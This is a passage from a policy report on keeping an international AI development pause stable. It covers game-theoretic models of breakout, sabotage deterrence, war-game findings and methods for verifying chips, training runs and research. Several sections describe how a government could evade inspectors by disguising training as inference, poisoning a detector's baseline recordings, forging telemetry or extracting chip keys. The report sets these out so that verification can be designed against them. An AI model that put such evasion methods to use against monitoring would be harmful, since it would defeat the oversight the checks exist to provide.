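The incentive to cheat also depends on how close AGI seems. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. While AGI seems distant, a country that cheats gives up many rounds of cooperation, so restraint can last if both countries benefit more in the meantime from cautious development than from racing each other. As AGI gets closer, a country that cheats gives up less and has a better chance of winning the race. A deal would therefore be easiest before either country thinks AGI is near. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,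 also for RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### How long a pause can last

Gan's model combines these incentives with an estimate of how quickly a cheating country could catch up. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind, and at first 81% of its progress comes from what it picks up from the leader (diffusion).

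For this reason, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. In a simplified version, the follower starts six steps behind and at first moves one step a month, with 0.8 of a step coming from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion supplies only 0.4 of a step a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on the 0.2 from its own research.

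If both countries pause, they stop improving their models but continue to acquire chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that research speed doubles when compute quadruples. A secret project that the follower started a year into the pause would therefore do research twice as fast as one started on the first day, and would catch up with the still-paused leader in 8.61 months. A project started after two years would need only 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the countries' models would not have changed.

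If the leader can restart its own research immediately, its response window is as long as the catch-up time.

Gan then assigns each outcome a value that combines the chance of catastrophe, the benefits of survival, a share of control over the future and the cost of development. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, while one that keeps waiting as its rival advances gets 0.6. These values make the situation a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would cheat.

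Monitoring can change this by making detection likely enough. A cheating country gains 0.7 if it succeeds. If its rival discovers the breakout in time, the race resumes and the cheating country ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied. The deterrence condition is met when the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32%, because cheating then has no expected gain.

Each country will join only if it still prefers the deal to racing after paying for the monitoring (the participation condition). Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. A shorter response window gives inspectors less time to detect cheating, so a 32% chance of detecting it costs more.

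| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

After 18.9 months of the pause, the window has shrunk to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than accept the cost of inspections.

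Gan changes the assumptions one at a time to see how far this date moves.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
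| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Matched safety research makes a compliant pause safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement worth more and cheating less tempting. The agreement would have to require and verify this research along with the pause.

Equal compute makes an agreement harder because the follower no longer depends on copying the leader. On the first day of a pause, a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch the halted leader. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could tolerate a catch-up time as short as 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most between close rivals.

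Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring behind these dates. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may fail in month 12.4. The window shrinks in all of Gan's variations that begin with some time to respond, so this result is more robust than the dates. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, and it would be much easier to maintain if the parties limited new chips as well as new models.

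A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard for deterrence, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Many governments would find that hard to defend to their own generals, even if it deters cheating in the model. A government that wanted to catch 90% of breakouts would need about six times as much monitoring. Even on the first day, that monitoring would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth in the main example.

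On the other hand, Gan may make cheating look too attractive, because the model treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive success. In the main example, even if a follower cheated from the first day, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause and then restarted would still be the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

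Greater fear of AI does not necessarily strengthen the agreement either. It makes restraint more valuable, but it can also weaken the threat to restart that enforces restraint. In the main example, a full race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project scenario behind the model is much more dangerous, and when Gan uses its risks, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1 but fails again in month 10.4.

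Even if both of Gan's conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country will cheat if it expects the other to. The model shows that a pause could hold for a time, but not that the two countries would choose it.

Gan also simulates a leader that slows down alone, which bears on Amodei's plan to begin with the democracies. If both countries race at full speed, catastrophe follows 80% of the time. If the leader waits before using new models for research, its own programme becomes safer, but the global risk rises to 87%. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the global risk to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which lets an unrestrained follower catch up. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort to safety, the global risk falls to 29%. But this assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger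 from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 94%.

### What would deter a breakout

The punishment for cheating in Gan's model is that the other country resumes development. In the main example this threat is believable, because a country that has discovered cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. The restart has to be quick, because each month of delay brings the end of cooperation forward by about four months. Countries would therefore want to keep their researchers and data centres ready throughout the pause, which would also make a breakout easier.

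Sanctions could reduce the gain from cheating. With Gan's values, a penalty of 0.7 that applied even if cheating succeeded would remove the incentive to cheat. But a country with a decisive lead might be able to ignore sanctions, and trade restrictions usually take longer to have an effect than the few months available. Sanctions look most useful against a country that its rivals catch early and that still needs foreign chips.

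In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that does not require a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks for fear of retaliation. The AI Safety Newsletter's article of the same name explains that a country that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it will either be able to undermine their security or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks. A government that expects sabotage might never start.

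The nuclear comparison works only if sabotage comes early enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that in a nuclear stand-off, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because the other side can strike back. In an AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate once the winner has its AI. MAIM is meant to solve this by having rivals retaliate before the project is complete.

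*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that threats of sabotage never settle into an equilibrium, and that uncertainty about them makes miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to their critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think governments would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the task is to make those threats more stable. This is a reasonable prediction about what governments would want to do, but it does not answer the worry about miscalculation, because a government that wants to make such threats can still misjudge when a rival will carry out its own.

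Katzke and Futerman see the danger of attack as a reason not to race at all. They think a country that was losing the race might launch a limited strike, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would not escalate. Secrecy doesn't solve the leader's problem, because its rivals keep up if their spies can steal its work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

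Sabotage might be less dangerous inside an agreement, where the parties could define in advance what counts as a violation. A cyberattack that set a secret project back by three months would also give the other country roughly three more months in which discovering the project was still useful. But somebody has to find the project first, and good cyber-defence makes the attack harder, because a data centre that can keep out criminals and spies can also keep out a treaty partner trying to enforce the deal. If cyber-defence became very strong, governments would have to rely more on resumed development or on physical attack, which is much more likely to start a war.

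### War games

In a war game, people can try actions that are missing from the short list of choices a formal model gives each government. The best-documented example for AI races is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed to let decision-makers test their assumptions. The *Intelligence Rising* page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions for different audiences, including online, tabletop and board games.

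Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* describes a version of the game in which teams play the United States, China, or the technology companies Tencent and Alphabet. They choose actions and negotiate over several rounds. The designers look for players who have worked on developing or regulating AI. *Exploring AI futures through role play* reports that an early version went through two years of development and more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants.

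*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games run over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with governments', and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* cites another observation from the same study, that countries running second in the race regularly went to war. The simulation study attributes these wars to the lack of a treaty guaranteeing other states' autonomy after very powerful AI arrived. Without that guarantee, countries not allied with the winner could see its AI as a threat to their existence.

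This suggests that an agreement could be useful without itself slowing AI. If countries promised to respect each other's independence, losing the race would be less frightening. By the reasoning of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller gap between winning and losing would also make a pause easier to reach. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise.

The study of 43 Intelligence Rising games is weaker evidence than that number suggests, because its findings come from structured interviews with three senior facilitators, not from a statistical comparison of the games. Shahar Avin, who began the collaboration that produced the game, also co-wrote the study. The rules of any such game reflect its designers' beliefs about how AI will develop and what it will be able to do, and those beliefs affect how often players think war is worthwhile. The frequency of war in the game therefore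 does not give the probability of war between real states. To find out whether a treaty helps, researchers would need to run otherwise identical games with and without one and compare the results.

Role-play is better at revealing moves that a model has left out. In Gan's model and in RAND's, the trailing country can race or hold back, but it cannot attack. Players of Intelligence Rising could attack, and often did. If real governments expected such attacks, they would have to count the risk of war among the harms of racing. In the RAND table, greater shared harm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

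## Can compliance be checked? Chips, training runs and research

Gan's model assumes that countries can buy a given chance of detecting a breakout. Whether they can in practice depends on what inspectors can find out. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are computing. If the agreement also restricts research, inspectors must know whether anyone is doing prohibited research, possibly with a few chips in an office.

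Two surveys set out most of the methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries could locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that a safety test was run on the right model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of checks: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own, so a cheating country would have to defeat all six. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Both surveys assume the cheating party is a government with plenty of money and skill.

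| Method | What it could show | Stage at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Companies hold records; no international register |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Available |
| Physical inspection | Where declared chips are | Ready, given access |
| Location signals from chips | Where chips are, without a visit | Needs new or modified chips |
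| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Prototype, tested on single chips |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator's logs are true | Methods exist, but no computer that rivals both trust |
| Network gateway | Whether a data centre's traffic matches its logs | Design |
| Security features in chips | What a chip is running | Basic versions on sale, not secure against a state |
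| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Ready |
| National intelligence | Secret projects | In use |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a cheating country may not need a large building, and small ones are hard to spot. Chips are easier to track because few companies make them. AI Frontiers proposes that the leading producers hand over their production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the chips each country declares. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) add in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that inspectors would also have to monitor the chip factories, and that an international body would need to keep a register of powerful chips.

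A country could evade the chip register by buying through shell companies, reporting working chips as scrapped, or diverting chips from a factory on its own soil. Chips sold before the register began are the hardest to account for.

How many missing chips would matter depends on the limit. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 29,000 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a thousand chips can do it in 29 days and 80 chips in a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100 times as much computation, which is 100,000 chips for 29 days or about 8,000 for a year. If a country has a million chips and the inspectors' count is 1% too low, the missing 10,000 are enough to complete the larger run within a year. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip in the country.

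Satellite images and electricity records are also better at revealing large clusters than small ones. With their servers and cooling, 8,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, which requires a substantial grid connection and visible cooling equipment. Eighty draw about a tenth of a megawatt, no more than many office buildings. A government could also hide the larger cluster inside a factory or military base that already uses a lot of power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

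At declared sites, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The host can move chips between visits, though cameras and surprise visits make this harder. It can also refuse entry, but a refusal is at least a warning. Inspectors can only visit places they know about.

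A chip could also report its location by answering coded messages from servers in several places. The delay before each answer arrives would limit how far the chip could be from that server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. The chip can appear farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but it can't appear closer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another machine near the servers and move the chip elsewhere.

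### What the chips are computing

Most proposed agreements would let data centres keep running existing models, which is called inference, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. Several teams tested ways to do this in 2026.

One way to check what a chip is doing is to measure its power use, which dips briefly at each step of training as the chip updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current, their software could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on.

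They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For each disguise, they tested software that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth spread small updates to a limited set of weights among ordinary inference. The software caught it only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so the 1,000 chips that needed 29 days for 10²⁴ FLOP would need 40–94 days, which gives inspectors more time to notice.

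Chips also report their own power use and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but caught the hardest disguise tested only 43% of the time. The operator controls the reporting software and could forge the readings. Inspectors can avoid this problem by using their own probe.

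Inspectors cannot collect examples of every way to disguise prohibited work, so Kimpson (2026) built a detector that learns only from recordings of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). On the test day it caught all 188 scored bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

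The detector's weakness is the recordings it learns from. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the detector treats training as normal. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level was enough to hide the training run that was hardest to detect. The detector gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and then test the detector on examples of cheating.

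Kimpson used a single chip and a very small model, and did not test the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's method. In a real data centre with 1,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would add up to about 2,700 a day. Inspectors could not investigate anywhere near that many by hand, though the recordings are too short to establish the true rate.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work a chip could have done given its power reading, rather than what kind of work it did. According to Kimpson, the answer becomes much more precise if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

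The operator logs every job and saves snapshots of each model during training. Inspectors pick a random stretch of training, repeat it from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. If the logged jobs are genuine and account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little is left for a secret run. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up only 0.8% of the 3.65 million chip-days that 10,000 chips provide in a year, and only 0.08% of what 100,000 chips provide. An operator could hide that much time by slightly overstating how long honest jobs take, so inspectors need to know very accurately how fast each job should run. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

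Repeating the work exactly is also difficult. *OVIG* (2026) explains that software optimised for fast training does not readily give the same results twice. If inspectors accept near matches, they leave some room for cheating. A country will not let a rival load the country's best model onto just any computer, so the re-running needs a secure cluster that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Mathematical proofs that a computation was done as claimed would remove the need to trust anyone's hardware, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the extra computation they require as the main obstacle, and *OVIG* finds that they require too much for routine training of large models.

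In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway that would tie the logs to the data that actually entered and left a data centre. All traffic would pass through the gateway, which would compute a short digital fingerprint (a hash) of each piece and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The operator would keep the data, but inspectors could later demand the data behind any fingerprint, and altered data would no longer match it. Optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

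Random checks are efficient if enough of the records are false. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The chance falls to 27% if only one in 10,000 is false.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the building, but it would not prevent the computing itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone leaving with a disk. A few pages of research findings would be much easier to smuggle out than a model's weights.

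Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, which they think would take only small changes to existing equipment. The slow connections could still carry text, which needs little bandwidth, but chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. A country could respond with training methods that exchange less data. A single group could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about 226 days, although 10²⁶ would take it 62 years. The restriction would therefore work much better for a high limit on training compute than for a low one.

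Chips could eventually do most of this checking themselves. Some already verify their own software when they start, or run programs in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read. A chip might also keep a signed log of everything it runs. Baker and colleagues think such features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error.

A government that owns a chip can tamper with it in a laboratory. AI Frontiers mentions techniques such as extracting its keys and changing its contents with a laser. Each side would also have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method can rule out flaws planted in a chip by a capable state, and nobody can patch them once the chip has shipped. One remedy is a separate secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that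 engineers could design and test one version within two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures as work to be done.

Protecting a model's weights from theft also makes these checks more useful. If the weights stay inside one data centre, inspectors monitoring it can see every use of the model.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Even a perfect count of chips and operations would not hold AI capability constant, because algorithms would keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates these gains at about sixfold a year, twice the rate used in the MIRI treaty. The table shows how long it would be before developers could stay under a lower limit and still match a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of an agreement.

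| Limit | Gains of threefold a year | Gains of sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

These times may be too short, because both rates come from years in which compute was also growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many improvements help most in large training runs. The transformer reduced the compute needed, relative to the design before it, by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 in runs of 10¹⁷. If an agreement stopped runs from growing, developers would benefit less from such inventions and might find fewer of them. The limit would probably last longer than 2.6 years, but nobody has measured progress under a cap.

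Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

A law that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the leading companies. According to a Chinese technology report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of theirs.

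The effect on an international agreement is less clear. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A would publish new algorithms on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored, but the disclosure suggests that much smaller clusters might be enough. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" models need not include the strongest. Nesov guesses that one of the strongest took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods of late 2026 would reduce this to about 10²⁶. Another commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that the plan's pause could not last as long.

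That conclusion seems right, though the change is moderate. At the sixfold rate, each halving of the compute that a frontier model needs lets it fit under a fixed limit less than five months sooner. A secret project of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need 8,000 chips for a year, which a government could hide more easily than a small company. The disclosure weakens high thresholds more than it weakens the MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still far below 10²⁶.

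Limits on single training runs also don't cover the experiments that come before those runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies use large amounts of compute to test methods before committing to an expensive run. A developer could keep every run under the limit while using far more compute in total, and find more efficient methods along the way.

Inspectors could instead measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before post-training. Companies would not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but objects that it takes no account of post-training. Radar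 Digital gives the example of three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning (training by reward), which Kaplan thinks could create safety risks of its own.

Anthropic would combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. These come closer to what an agreement is meant to control but are harder to check from outside, since a sensor on a power cable cannot measure how much of a company's research its AI does.

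### Checking research

A hidden training run needs many chips, but hidden research may not. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took no more than roughly 10²¹ FLOP or eight H100s to develop. At the rate used above, eight H100s can perform 10²¹ FLOP in less than four days. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

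Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so researchers with only a few chips eventually need more compute to find the good ones. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every training run on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had published or declared. A secret group could still make a discovery, but it would risk exposure if it used a monitored cluster to build a large model. The check fails if the group also has a large secret cluster.

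Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most useful for finding secret projects. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties they help to collect, and have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. A government could respond by threatening the relatives of anyone who talks and by choosing a small, loyal team. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 such people has a 63% chance of exposure that year, and one with ten has a 10% chance.

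Secret projects now need both experts and chips, but as AI does more of the research, they will need fewer people and eventually only chips. Scher calls unknown data centres the hardest part of the whole problem. Interviews will also become less useful because there will be fewer people to question. They are simple to organise, but they depend on catching people in lies, and scientists have not established that polygraphs work for this kind of screening.

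Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, trace payments for chips and recruit insiders without the other country's permission. The target can respond with counter-intelligence and better computer security, so successful cyber-defence would make one of the main ways of finding a secret project less effective. Agencies also dislike revealing their sources, so an accusation may not convince anyone else.

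Scher favours automatic checks at companies that declare themselves. An AI system would read code, experiment logs and research documents, and pass only suspicious items to a person. Inspectors would have to make sure the system received all the material and nobody had tricked it. Companies could also submit research plans in advance and results before publication. Scher warns that several of the measures would need careful safeguards against abuse.

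Legal restrictions on research could work without catching everyone, because most people and investors avoid work that could send them to prison. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Suppose it fell to 10% and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Efficiency gains would drop from sixfold a year to about 1.2-fold, and a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ after about 26 years instead of 2.6. The threat of prison would not deter AI systems that do research, however. Even so, a compute limit without a research limit would probably need to be tightened every few years.

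### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator embedded in an AI company does not have to infer a training run from power use, because company records show who started each job and what it was for. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would track three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

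In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic allowed it to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous.

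Inspectors can therefore learn much that they cannot pass on. This may be acceptable within one country, because the government can give its regulators the unedited report. But a rival government would be unlikely to slow its own companies without seeing the evidence behind the inspectors' conclusions. It would want its own inspectors there, or a neutral body allowed to answer a few narrow questions, such as whether any training run had exceeded the limit.

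Nuclear power and banking both offer precedents for resident AI evaluators. Every American nuclear plant has had resident inspectors since 1978, and American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. But bank supervisors have missed some problems and failed to get others fixed. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of derivatives trades in 2012, and a US Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left data about those trades out of its routine reports. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, did not do enough to make the bank fix them. An AI evaluator would need direct access to the original records and a regulator willing to act on bad news.

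Evaluators can also be too few, or too friendly with the staff they work beside. A company that wanted to cheat could run the forbidden project at another site. Embedded evaluators therefore provide strong evidence only about what a known company does on known computers.

### Whether auditors are enough today

Scher and Thiergart partly agree with Choussat and Khoja that inspectors with full access could start without new technology. They think most technical methods need years of research, but physical access can often replace them. They therefore consider verification probably feasible even at short notice, if governments want it enough. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They expect methods based on people to give some assurance with little preparation, but think states will probably be able to evade the chip and network methods until engineers make substantial progress.

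Much of the disagreement is about secrecy. An inspector who can read all of a company's code does not need a tamper-proof chip to find out what the company is training. The new hardware is mainly meant to let inspectors find this out without showing the code to a rival. Governments willing to expose their companies' secrets can start with auditors, while the rest will have to wait for equipment, some of which has only been designed or tried on a single chip. Two years of development would be a long delay if AI is already speeding up its own progress.

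Auditors can also check some limits better than others. They could credibly check a ban on AI systems running their own research at the largest companies, because that work leaves extensive records and uses a great deal of compute. But neither auditors nor the proposed hardware could guarantee that nobody anywhere was training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, because someone could use a secret cluster of older chips that lack the hardware.

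Such a cluster also weakens the claim that six layers give six chances of catching a cheat. If each layer independently has a 20% chance of detecting a violation in time, the six together have a 74% chance. If the violation uses unregistered chips without sensors or network taps, only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence remain, and the chance falls to 49%. It falls further if the staff are loyal enough to defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. A 49% chance would be enough to deter cheating in Gan's main example, which requires 32%, but a government that insisted on catching nine violations in ten would need each of the three remaining layers to succeed more than half the time.

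## The record of arms control and other treaties between rivals

Rival states have occasionally agreed to limit dangerous technologies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in over 50 years, but only two major ones for all other weapons since the Second World War. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this rarity puzzling. If two countries each add a hundred missiles, both spend heavily and neither gains an advantage, so both would be better off agreeing not to.

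### What inspection gives away

Fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals often fail to agree on arms control, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that countries refuse such access because inspectors would also learn things that would help in a war. In their formal model, one country could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The inspecting country must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

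The faster a secret programme could succeed, the better inspectors' yearly chance of catching it must be to deter cheating. Suppose a programme costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year. Compared with having no deal, success is worth 50 to the cheating country and keeping the deal is worth 20. A year of cheating then has an expected benefit of 4 (10% of 50, minus the cost), but the country loses the 20 if inspectors catch the programme, or if it succeeds and becomes public. If future years count as much as the present one, inspectors need only an 11% chance each year of catching a programme that has not yet succeeded. If the yearly chance of success is 25%, they need a 43% chance.

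The model also implies that if inspection revealed only whether each country was complying, the two countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That is too simple for real governments, which have domestic opponents to satisfy, but there is good evidence for the trade-off itself.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, and it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think it obstructed them mainly to protect Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots against him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how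 he was protected. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this explanation. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Gan's model of an AI pause includes the resources that monitoring requires, but not the risk of exposing information to a rival. If inspections also helped a rival plan an attack, cooperation would become impossible sooner than the model's month 18.9. Threats of sabotage increase this risk, because a rival could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. Plan A and whole-lab inspection both combine openness with such threats.

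The technology also affects how much inspectors need to see and how many unrelated secrets they learn. They need less access if military and civilian versions look different, as a battleship and a cargo ship do. They learn fewer unrelated secrets if the technology is separate from other activities, as it is in a uranium enrichment plant. Anti-satellite weapons have neither advantage. For example, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. American and Soviet negotiators failed to ban these weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet side wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the United States feared that inspections would expose its other satellites.

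AI looks at least as difficult, because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and one data centre may serve both banks and armies. A limit on training compute avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to every large run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The economic cost would have been enormous. A compute limit is much milder, but it also gains simplicity by giving up useful civilian technology.

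### Warships and missiles

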